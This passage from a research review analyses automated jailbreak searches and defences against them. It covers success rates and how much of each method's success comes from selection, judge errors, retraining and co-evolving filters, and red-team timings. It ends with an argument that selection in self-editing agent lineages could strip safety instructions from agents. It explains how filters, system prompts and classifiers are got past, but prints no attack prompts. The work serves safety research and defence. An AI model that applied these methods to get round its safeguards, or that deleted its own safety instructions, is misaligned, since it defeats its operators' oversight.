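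If selection matters, an evolutionary search should beat independent tries that use the same number of queries to the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 200 HarmBench requests and five models, with a limit of 100 queries per request. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight models from OpenAI. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests jailbroken within the limit.

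| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Average of five models | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

Best-of-N had the highest average of the four, but its lead over Rainbow Teaming comes almost entirely from one model, gpt-oss-120b. Without that model, Best-of-N averages 83.9% and Rainbow Teaming 82.4%. Rainbow Teaming's score of zero on gpt-oss-120b may also understate what the method can do, since it reached 22% there when a different model rewrote the prompts, and 47% on the requests from JailbreakBench.

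The comparison also disadvantages the evolutionary methods in other ways. He and colleagues reimplemented them with a rewriting model a tenth the size of the original Rainbow Teaming's. When they switched to another model of about the same size, AutoDAN's average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The limit of 100 queries also leaves little time for improvements to build up. On JailbreakBench, Best-of-N led Rainbow Teaming by 7 points after one query and by 1.4 points after 100, so the result might have been different with more queries. Still, within this limit, none of the three evolutionary methods did better on average than random noise.

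Counting queries to the target leaves out the computation used by the model that rewrites the prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting all arithmetic operations instead, which puts rewriting, judging and gradient steps on one scale. He et al. object that outsiders can't measure these operations for closed models. Best-of-N uses no rewriting model, so it would probably compare better with other methods if total computation were counted.

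ReNeLLM performed best in He and colleagues' main comparison. It uses a model to rewrite the request, then places the result in a ready-made scenario. Its success rate averaged 98.7%, with about four queries needed. A set of eight hand-written templates, each tried once, reached 90.7%. Good starting material and a good rewriter seem to have mattered more here than evolutionary search.

Best-of-N, which relies on random noise, did much worse on newer models. In a stricter test with 20 queries per request and GPT-4o as judge, its success rate averaged 7% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP, in which a model proposes new versions of a prompt and the program prunes the weak ones, averaged 35%. This is better evidence for guided search, because random changes seldom work on these models. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of having a model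 rewrite the prompts.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of guidance, though it searches among a model's possible responses to a fixed prompt, not among prompts. With the same number of tokens, guided search found jailbreaks in 7.0% of cases on Llama 2 7B, compared with 3.9% for random sampling. On Vicuna 7B, the figures were 95.3% and 91.4%. Guidance added three to four percentage points on each model, which nearly doubled the rate on Llama 2 but was a small relative increase on Vicuna.

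The response budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one attack a single response per request and another up to 25. The first attack had a success rate of 32% and the second 64%. When they allowed both up to five responses, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. This change also cut the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

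### Removing parts of each search

In the original experiments, the researchers also ran controls in which they removed one component and repeated the search. These controls hold more constant than a comparison between different attacks does, but only some of them alter selection.

AutoDAN's ablations do not isolate the effect of selection. Liu and colleagues began with a plain genetic algorithm that mutated a generic starting prompt by swapping synonyms. It succeeded on 27% of requests on Llama 2. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak prompt raised this to 42%, having a language model write the mutations raised it to 56%, and adding the two-level search raised it to 61%. The handwritten prompt and the language model's mutations thus account for 29 of the 61 points. The first 27 points come from a search that already combines selection with a large number of tries. Separating the two would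 have required a version that generated just as many prompts but chose the parents without regard to score.

The plain genetic algorithm stalled early and the two-level search did not, yet their success rates differed by only five percentage points. Perhaps most of AutoDAN's successful jailbreaks came early in the search, after little selection.

GPTFuzzer's best-known control seems to be evidence that selection contributes to its success. Yu and colleagues started the search with only the human-written templates that had failed on every question they tried on Llama 2. The search still got answers to 21 of the 46 hardest questions, after 359 queries on average. One possible explanation is that the failed templates improved step by step until one worked.

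That can't have happened if each question started with a fresh pool, as Yu and colleagues' description suggests. Only successful templates enter the pool, and the search on a single question stops at the first success, so every template tried before then is an altered copy of a human-written one. None of these copies is altered again. Since no template has earned a reward yet, the rule for choosing which one to alter can only spread the tries among the human-written templates. The same applies to the 43 questions that GPTFuzzer solved from the full set of templates and the 46 it solved from the best five.

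The averages that Yu and colleagues report are consistent with independent tries that all have the same chance of success. Solving 21 of 46 questions within 500 queries implies a chance of about 0.12% per query. If each unsolved question counts as 500 queries, the expected average is about 375, and the reported average is 359. For the full set of templates, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.54% and an average of 172, against a reported 178. Both calculated averages are within 5% of the reported ones.

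Good seeds also raise the chance of success. The five best templates needed an average of 22 queries per success, which implies a chance of about 4.5% per query, more than 35 times the chance with the failed templates.

Inheritance can affect the results when GPTFuzzer searches for templates that work on many questions, because the search continues after a success and new templates can become parents. Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent in this setting, using the same number of queries for each. On Llama 2, choosing at random produced a best template that worked on 37% of questions, compared with 29% for taking templates in rotation, 55% for the upper-confidence-bound rule, and 60% for their own tree-based rule.

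So a better rule for choosing parents added about 23 points over random choice. That may understate the effect of selection, since the random version also discarded templates that failed on every question. But there is only one figure for each rule, so chance could account for part of the gap.

The quality of the seeds mattered much less in this test. The search found a template that worked on 53% of questions when it started from the failed templates, and one that worked on 57% when it started from the best five. Cumulative selection could explain how the poor seeds nearly caught up, but testing 500 templates and reporting the best would also raise the result.

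The kinds of change the mutating model could make also mattered. When Yu and colleagues restricted it to one of its five kinds at a time, the best template worked on between 23% and 47% of questions, with crossover doing best.

Rainbow Teaming has the most informative controls. In one, Samvelyan and colleagues had the program write every new prompt from scratch instead of altering one from the archive. The program still kept the more effective prompt in each cell, so this was a best-of-many search without inheritance. In the other, new prompts could descend only from the prompt already in the same cell. The full method had a higher success rate than either version on Llama 2 7B, which suggests that inheritance helped, partly because prompts in one category could descend from prompts in another.

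Samvelyan and colleagues report results without inheritance for a harmless variant of the search, which looked for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong. With inheritance, the search reached an average fitness of 0.91 and filled 97% of the archive, compared with 0.79 and 90% when it only wrote fresh questions and kept the best. Inheritance made a clear difference, but selection without it achieved most of the fitness and coverage.

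The comparison of Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on JailbreakBench used the same rewriting model for both. As judged by Llama Guard, PAIR jailbroke 11 behaviours and Rainbow Teaming jailbroke 41, although PAIR generated twice as many prompts. But some of the difference may come from Rainbow Teaming's handwritten examples rather than its archive.

Allowing near-copies can raise the success rate further, but it reduces variety. Without the filter that rejects near-copies of a parent, 99% of the prompts in the archive worked, instead of 92%, but their wording overlapped far more because a few strong prompts had spread across many cells. Selection caused this spread, but the number of successful prompts then overstates how many different weaknesses the search found.

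### Mistakes by the judge

All of these comparisons rely on a judge. Yu and colleagues tested five automatic judges on 1,540 responses they had labelled by hand. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, found only 34% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 9% of the other responses. The accuracy they report implies that about 35% of the responses were true jailbreaks, but keyword matching would have put the figure at about 18%.

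Keyword matching erred in the opposite direction in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Across eight attacks and three models, it gave an average success rate of 68.3%, while the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers gave 26.8%. The largest gap was for an attack that scored 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the stricter judge. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed for this attack, 31 just restated the request. Because keyword matching misses answers that include a warning and also counts nonsense without a warning as a success, no fixed correction can make its results accurate.

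False alarms are a bigger problem in a long search, because a single one is enough to count as a success. The classifier that Yu and colleagues trained was the most accurate of the five judges and wrongly flagged 2.7% of responses. At that rate, a search that received 22 harmless responses would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

The error rate on Llama 2 must have been much lower, since in the test with failed templates the classifier flagged only about one response in 800, correctly or not. But even an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 18 false successes among the 46 questions, and GPTFuzzer had 21 successes. Without a check by hand, we can't tell how many of the 21 were real.

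Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged successes by hand and reclassified false alarms as failures, which changed their results. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the success rate seems to level off at high numbers of tries. They explain that the search had stopped on those false alarms, so the plateau doesn't show a real limit.

Samvelyan and colleagues took a different precaution by having separate classifiers assess the final archive. They compared verdicts from people, GPT-4 and Llama Guard on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with people on 81% of them and Llama Guard on 78%. Two people agreed with each other on 83%, so human judges would not settle every case either.

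The choice of classifier matters most when successes are rare. On JailbreakBench, switching from the benchmark's own classifier to Llama Guard raised the number of successes from 8 to 66 for Rainbow Teaming and from 1 to 14 for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming had more under both classifiers, so the ranking of the two methods is more trustworthy than their success rates.

In a cybersecurity test, Rainbow Teaming filled its archive with prompts that an automatic evaluator rated as 100% successful on four models. Human experts put the success rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. The search had used the same kind of evaluator to choose its prompts, so it favoured any prompt that scored well, including those the evaluator wrongly counted as successes. A perfect score after such a search partly measures how well the prompts suit the evaluator.

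### Whether the answers are any use

A model can stop refusing and still give a poor answer. StrongREJECT, a set of scoring instructions for jailbreak tests, takes this into account. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues gave these instructions to a judge model they chose and required a score above 0.5. A response with middling ratings of 3 for both specificity and convincingness scores exactly 0.5, so it fails.

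They then ran AutoDAN again. On Vicuna 7B, its success rate was 100% by keywords and 64% by StrongREJECT's criteria. On the newer Qwen3 8B, the rates were 86% and 46%. If their judge was right, between a third and a half of the apparent successes were too vague or unconvincing to count. They had not validated the judge against human labels for this purpose, although their informal reading of the repeated-request experiment mostly agreed with it.

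He and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are more extreme. GPT-4o judged that the set of eight hand-written templates succeeded on 11% of requests, but when it used StrongREJECT's instructions, it gave an average score of 0.014 across all requests. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged at most about 0.13 out of 1. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.63 for GPT-5, so the loss of quality varies a lot between models.

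Specific and convincing answers can also be wrong. Researchers call a loss of accuracy after a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". To measure it, testers need questions with known answers, which they can ask the same model with and without the jailbreak. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming's safety tests scored compliance or harmfulness rather than accuracy. Their success rates measure how often refusals failed, but are much weaker evidence of how much competent help an attacker would get.

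### How much of the headline figures survives

AutoDAN's 60.8% success rate on Llama 2 has held up worst in later tests. HarmBench reported 0.5%, but it used different requests and a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues used AdvBench requests and keyword matching, as in the original test, and got only 4%, or zero by StrongREJECT's criteria. They used default settings and weren't trying to reproduce the original figure, so the software or the system prompt may explain the difference. Even so, a rate that falls this far when other people run the program is not a reliable estimate of how easily selection defeats a trained refusal. On Vicuna, the original 98% holds up under keyword matching, and about two thirds of it remains under the stricter judge.

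GPTFuzzer's 46 out of 46 may be close to the truth for an attacker with good templates, but it should count as evidence about rewriting and persistence rather than selection. Selection does explain part of the 60% for its best template, perhaps the 23 points by which it beat a random choice of parents. Rainbow Teaming's 92% is credible as a rate of unsafe responses from small, now old models. If expert reviewers discounted it as they did the cybersecurity results, it would fall to between 74% and 86%, and an unknown part of that would remain without inheritance.

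The premise that automated search overcomes trained refusals therefore holds for many of the models tested, but cumulative selection explains only part of the search's success. A refusal that fails once in 1,000 tries will eventually fail for anyone who can keep asking. An agent lineage might also encounter such rare failures by running many times, whether or not its developers select among its prompts.

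## Tests against strengthened and deployed defences

Most of the searches described so far attacked a model on its own, often without a system prompt or filter. Defenders can add both and retrain the model on the prompts that beat it. Attackers can then search again, so how well a defence seems to work depends heavily on the test. A *static attack* is a fixed list of prompts that worked earlier, usually on other targets. An *adaptive attack* is one that the tester adjusts to the defence.

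Many studies report only whether a defence can be broken, but the effort an attack takes also matters. If an expert gets past one safeguard in ten minutes and another in a full day, far fewer people could repeat the second attack.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

AutoDAN did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt. Liu and colleagues give no figures, but they compare the problem to vanishing gradients, in which the signal that guides a model's training becomes too weak to be useful. AutoDAN's fitness score was supposed to prevent this, because it can rank prompts even when they all fail. Perhaps the system prompt made a compliant opening so unlikely for every candidate that the remaining differences in score were of little help in choosing parents. If so, the system prompt weakened selection as well as blocking individual prompts.

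Samvelyan and colleagues measured how system prompts affect Rainbow Teaming. They ran the search against Llama 2 7B with no system prompt, with a short prompt that asks only for helpfulness, and with Meta's original prompt, which asks for helpful answers and lists kinds of harmful content to avoid. GPT-4 judged 92% of the final archive successful with no system prompt, 82% with the helpfulness prompt and 51% with Meta's prompt. Llama Guard's figures were higher, at 95%, 93% and 74% respectively.

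All three cases used the same model weights. By GPT-4's count, about 10 of the 41 points may come from having any system prompt at all, since the helpful prompt doesn't mention safety. The other 31 points depend on a few sentences, and anyone who rewrote the prompt without them would probably lose that protection.

Meta later withdrew the safety prompt because it made Llama 2 refuse too many harmless requests. About half of the attacks in the archive worked even with it in place, so the prompt made the search less productive but did not stop it.

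In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team picked the method they thought most likely to work. The automated methods were a gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, and a genetic algorithm in which a language model wrote the mutations. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

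Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are ways of arranging an agent's prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

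These defences are meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. The planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, like deleting a file, which the model would rightly do if the user asked. A trained refusal may therefore help little, and the 95% figure doesn't measure how often genetic search defeats refusals.

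The third prompt-level defence, RPO, does target jailbreaks. Its developers used an automatic search to find a safety prompt that blocked known attacks. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack against it succeeded on 98% of cases from HarmBench, and their gradient-based attack on 96%. They noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on the same models with and without these prompt-level defences. The defences seem to have blocked particular prompts but not any general approach.

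Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but it allows the attacker so much computing power that a success rate above 95% doesn't measure how much work an attack took. The rate also doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effects of many tries and a capable mutating model.

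People also broke these defences without automated search, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching in the contest. On a subset of the scenarios, people collectively succeeded every time, while the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, since one success by any of several hundred participants was enough, but it shows that the search missed attacks that people could find.

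### Retraining on the attacks that worked

Besides testing a system prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, Samvelyan and colleagues tried to strengthen the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it on prompts from Rainbow Teaming. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to 1,200 of these, and they fine-tuned the 7B model on the results. They kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

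After the fine-tuning, the success rate of the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack not used in the training, fell from 14% to zero on the JailbreakBench requests.

Then they ran Rainbow Teaming again, this time against the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked.

Both numbers matter because they describe different attackers. The 0.3% applies to someone using prompts collected before the retraining. The held-out prompts came from the same kind of search against the same model as the training prompts, so the test shows that the model could refuse new examples of attacks it had already learned about. Many attackers only copy prompts others have found, and retraining would probably stop most of them.

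The 39% applies to an attacker who can run the whole search again. The same number of iterations now produces 39 working prompts instead of 92, so each one takes about 2.4 times as many iterations on average. The remaining 61 cells of the archive still had no working prompt when the search stopped. Publishing only the held-out result would badly overstate the model's safety, but the retraining is still a large improvement.

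The retraining did little damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. An automatic rating of helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. These measures would mostly not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that more rounds of searching and retraining would make the model even more robust, but left that for later work.

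Nasr and colleagues' attacks on trained defences succeeded more often than the repeated Rainbow Teaming search. Their reinforcement learning attack defeated Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, in 100% of HarmBench cases. Static attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection. The genetic search raised this to 96%.

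They see a parallel with image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers trained those classifiers on fixed sets of attacks, and the defences kept failing against new ones. The exception was training in which a program searched for new attacks on the current model at every stage. Even that made the classifiers robust only to the kinds of attack the program searched for.

### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

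Several groups have since built this idea into language-model defences. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an evolving attacker supplies the training data for a classifier. The attacker keeps a pool of strategies, some collected from outside sources and others made by recombining and altering existing ones. A new strategy enters the pool only if it succeeds often enough on a test model and differs enough from those already there. The classifier, DARWIN-Guard, trains on the prompts the attacker produces against it, and its responses affect which strategies the attacker develops next.

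DARWIN-Guard is an external safeguard that leaves the underlying model unchanged. Earlier co-evolutionary systems, LSA and MAGIC, trained the model itself alongside an attacker. Qi and colleagues tested their own attacker against the models those projects released, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one. Co-evolution with one attacker evidently gave limited protection against a different one.

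DARWIN-Guard flagged an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the classifier Qi and colleagues started from. To see where the improvement came from, they trained other versions with the same budget and number of examples. One version, trained on a fixed set of prompts from the final attacker, flagged 89.6%. Another flagged 92.5%; for this one, the final attacker produced new prompts against the classifier during training but kept its pool of strategies fixed. Most of the gain therefore came from training on good attacks and directing them at the current classifier, and letting the attacker evolve as well added another 2.5 points.

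The benefit was clearer for unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues left some families of attack out of the training and tested the classifier on them as the attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time at first and still succeeded 26% of the time against the most advanced version. When the pool was fixed at 50 strategies, the final success rate was 49%.

Stopping the updates would leave a classifier vulnerable to newer attacks. Attacks from a pool of 150 strategies got past a classifier from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, while later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better. The classifiers retained what they had learned, but the attacker kept finding attacks that were new to them.

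A classifier can also raise its score by blocking more of everything. Qi and colleagues tested for this with JBB-Benign, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. DARWIN-Guard let 80.0% of them through, the highest share among the classifiers they compared. YuFeng-XGuard, which came closest to it on harmful prompts, let through only 59.0%.

To keep the pass rate on JBB-Benign high, DARWIN-Guard's training included harmless prompts, some of them disguised in the same ways as the attacks. The pass rate fell to 59.0% without the disguised harmless prompts and to 25.0% without any harmless prompts. The version trained without any also blocked more than 40% of the questions in PIQA, which ask about everyday tasks with physical objects. But it caught more harmful prompts than the finished DARWIN-Guard, so a test that counted only caught harmful prompts would have ranked it higher.

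Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. They warn that a defender rewarded only for stopping harmful requests can end up giving every input the same generic refusal. Their system, EvoSafety, therefore also rewards the defender when the protected model answers harmless maths questions correctly.

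The defender in EvoSafety is a small language model with a store of past attacks. For each prompt, it looks up the most similar attacks and writes a safety text. The operator can put this text before the prompt to make the main model more careful, or use it to decide whether to block the prompt. Blocking worked much better than adding the text. As a filter, EvoSafety stopped 99.61% of the attack prompts in the test, compared with about 85% for Qwen3Guard. When it only added the text, 11.6% of attacks still succeeded on average, and 15% to 22% succeeded when they came from an attack method not used in its training.

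Adding the new attack prompts to the store improved these results without further training. The success rate for the unfamiliar method fell from 14.8% to 4.3% on the smallest of the three protected models, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the largest. An operator could add prompts as soon as someone reports an attack, while retraining takes much longer.

The 99.61% is more comparable to the 0.3% for retrained Llama 2 than to the 39%, because Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on prompts that had already succeeded against unprotected models. A new search aimed at the finished filter would be a harder test. The filter also let through at least 99% of harmless inputs, but these were maths problems and exam questions, which hardly resemble attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how often the filter would block a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons.

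### Filters under attack

DARWIN-Guard and EvoSafety both moved the defence out of the protected model. The operator can replace an external filter without retraining anything else, but the filter is usually a language model or a smaller neural network, and an attacker can search for its mistakes too.

Four of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were classifiers that try to detect prompt injection. Their genetic search got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search received each classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could rank one blocked prompt above another, as AutoDAN can with its fitness score. Operators can make such a search harder, though not impossible, by withholding the confidence score.

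Another defence, MELON, runs an agent twice under different conditions and compares its actions. The genetic search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. When the mutating model also had a full description of the defence, the rate rose by about 19 points, to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a filter as sufficient. Combining several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks either.

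### Ten minutes or seven hours

Companies that run the most advanced models usually combine several safeguards, and academic tests seldom reproduce the full combination. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests such systems in cooperation with their developers. Its red team, specialists who act as attackers, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, each of which works on many harmful requests.

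AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer.

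The red team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so lenient judges or useless answers can't explain the successes. The seven hours therefore reflect an attack that still worked but took about 40 times as long as before.

Davies (2025), a member of the red team, calls expert time a rough metric in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The time depends on which attacks the experts already know, and a published jailbreak can cut it from hours to minutes for everyone else. The comparison also covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish a general rate of improvement.

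The red team's other timings vary just as much among systems of the same generation. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the newest models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Open-weight models were jailbroken quickly, because anyone who has the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters. Their developers also can't repair a copy someone else is running.

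AISI attributes the improvement to specific safeguards, such as extra safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Greater model capability doesn't seem to be the cause. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Upgrading an agent to a more capable model therefore won't necessarily make it correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

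Davies adds that the red team has answered every improvement in the defences with a more sophisticated attack, and expects this to continue. Attackers become more skilled as the defences become harder to break, so what took a specialist seven hours in 2025 could take less time once other people learn the same techniques.

### Attacks on models from 2026

Qi and colleagues tested the attacking half of their system, DARWIN-Attack, on four models from 2026. They allowed up to 60 queries for each HarmBench request and counted a request as jailbroken if GPT-4o judged that any of the responses fulfilled it. For comparison, they gave the same number of queries to TAP, an older guided search.

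| Model | TAP | DARWIN-Attack | DARWIN-Attack's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.7% | 99.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.7% | 93.0% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 93.7% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 78.2% | 28.2 |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much a robustness figure depends on the attack. A developer who had tested it only with TAP could have reported that it resisted more than 98% of requests, but DARWIN-Attack succeeded on more than three quarters with the same query limit. DARWIN-Attack was also much more successful than TAP against the other three models. All four models now have newer competitors, and a fixed score for any of them would have become outdated as quickly as the attacks used to obtain it.

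The average query counts are low, but they cover only the final attack. They leave out the earlier work in which Qi and colleagues built a pool of 200 strategies and tested each one on another model. GPTFuzzer's figure of 22 queries per question left out earlier work in a similar way. The strategy pool can be reused, so an attacker who already has it needs few queries, but an attacker without it would first have to build one.

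The results also suggest that breeding strategies, by recombining and altering existing ones, helps considerably against a strong model, though adding human inventions from outside sources helped at least as much. DARWIN-Attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 56.5% without breeding, and to 52.0% without new strategies from outside. A simpler program that also had 200 strategies, all collected from outside, and picked among them at random succeeded on 25.2% of requests. That program also couldn't use feedback to choose its next strategy, so its low score isn't due to the lack of breeding alone.

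The answers were often incomplete, with average scores of 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 modelled on StrongREJECT. AISI's universal jailbreaks had to meet a higher standard because they had to elicit accurate answers to a range of requests. This may partly explain why they took an expert hours, while DARWIN-Attack needed a few dozen queries.

### What repeated attempts cost

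Attackers can use ordinary development tools instead of specialised software. Developers commonly use automatic prompt optimisers to improve a model's performance on harmless tasks, but *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) reports that these optimisers can also make responses more dangerous when someone sets them that goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average danger score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tools are free, widely used and therefore easy to try, but the results on Claude suggest that ready-made tools are less effective against a well-defended model.

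Rewarding an optimiser for danger selects for danger directly, so we can't infer from these scores how an agent's safety would change if a developer used the same tools to improve its task performance.

The strongest deployed filters take much more work to bypass. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in 2026 an automated attack got past the classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed models. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Both companies have since added measures against it.

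The search also needed hundreds of thousands of queries and repeatedly set off the classifiers. AISI could continue because its accounts were exempt from bans. The company would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many flags. AISI therefore recommends that operators look for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well as checking each one separately. If a classifier judges each prompt in isolation, an attacker can keep trying because earlier blocked attempts don't affect how it judges the next one.

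A simple calculation shows how much this can change. Suppose an attempt gets past a filter once in 1,000 tries, and the filter flags every failure. An attacker who can keep trying needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the operator closes an account after 20 flagged attempts, the chance that any one account succeeds first is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.02

The attacker would then need about 50 accounts on average, although the filter is no more accurate. Real attempts aren't independent, and a search that learns from its failures would improve as it went on. But an operator who notices several accounts sending similar prompts can act before each has used up its 20 attempts.

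This kind of monitoring works only if the operator sees the failed attempts. An attacker who develops a prompt on their own copy of an open-weight model leaves the operator no record of those attempts, and may need only a few queries to try the result on a deployed system. But in the earlier transfer tests, prompts from a weakly defended model often failed on a better defended one, so the attacker may still have to do part of the search where the operator can see it.

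## When selection removes a safeguard from an agent lineage

None of the attacks on deployed systems changed the system under attack, whereas each new agent in a lineage is an edited version of its parent. The claim that safeguards won't survive this editing has four premises:

1. Repeated variation and selection of prompts gets past trained refusals.
2. Agents pass on their prompts, skills and code with changes, and some agents leave more copies than others.
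3. Agents that lack a safeguard leave more copies than agents that have it.
4. This continues for many generations, and nobody puts the safeguard back.

If agents without a safeguard leave more copies than agents with it for long enough, most agents will end up without it, however hard the underlying model is to jailbreak. The argument therefore doesn't need its premise about jailbreaks, which is the only premise that jailbreak experiments test. That premise mainly makes it sound plausible that agents without the safeguard leave more copies, a claim that needs evidence from the particular system.

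Some systems already meet the condition of unequal copying. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) says that evidence of Darwinian evolution among deployed agents would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Mass copying alone isn't enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to this standard within a run, because its program chooses some agents as parents more often than others.

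### An attacker's prompt and an agent's own

An agent lineage that edits its own prompt can remove a safety instruction with a single deletion. A jailbreak search has to find text that overcomes a safeguard still in force, so a prompt-level safeguard is more fragile in a lineage than under attack. A trained refusal is harder to remove by editing the prompt, though the edits might weaken it much as a jailbreak does.

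The other differences mostly help the safeguard survive. Agent developers usually score finished tasks, not bypasses, so a safeguard affects the score only when it gets in the way of a task or prevents a mistake. Jailbreak results apply most directly when a model refuses harmless tasks that look dangerous, as Llama 2 did under Meta's safety prompt. A revised system prompt that makes the model refuse less would raise the task score, so selection could produce something like a jailbreak inside the agent's own instructions.

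Feedback is also slower and noisier for agents than for a prompt that can be tested with a single reply. An agent's score comes from a batch of tasks, and luck can affect that score more than a safeguard does. If one agent would solve 80% of all possible tasks and another 82%, and each attempts 100 at random, the better agent scores higher only about 64% of the time.

Jailbreak searches also often start from effective prompts, such as GPTFuzzer's best human-written templates. A developer, however, normally starts a lineage from an agent that is supposed to behave well, so a variant without the safeguard has to appear before selection can spread it. Such a variant may appear quickly if one careless rewrite is enough to remove the safeguard.

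A failed jailbreak usually uses up one query, and one success makes up for any number of failures. By contrast, an agent that breaks a rule may lose its score for the task, or its developer may delete it, and those penalties can recur in every generation.

### How fast a costly safeguard disappears

A simple model from population genetics shows how large these effects have to be. Suppose every agent either has a safeguard or lacks it, and copies inherit this exactly. An agent with the safeguard leaves 1 − c copies for every copy left by an agent without it, where c is the safeguard's *fitness cost*. Suppose also that the population is large, generations don't overlap, and c stays constant.

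Let O be the number of agents with the safeguard divided by the number without it. These odds shrink by the same factor in each generation:

O_t = O_0 (1 − c)^t

If 99% of agents have the safeguard at the start, the odds are 99 to 1. Half the agents lack it once the odds fall to 1, which takes

t = ln 99 / −ln(1 − c)

generations. That is about 90 generations for c = 0.05 and 13 for c = 0.30. These values, like the others in the worked examples below, are illustrations and don't come from measurements of real agents.

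With c = 0.05, 91% of agents still have the safeguard after 45 generations, but only 9% do after 135. A developer who checked the population once, early on, could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the safeguard was stable.

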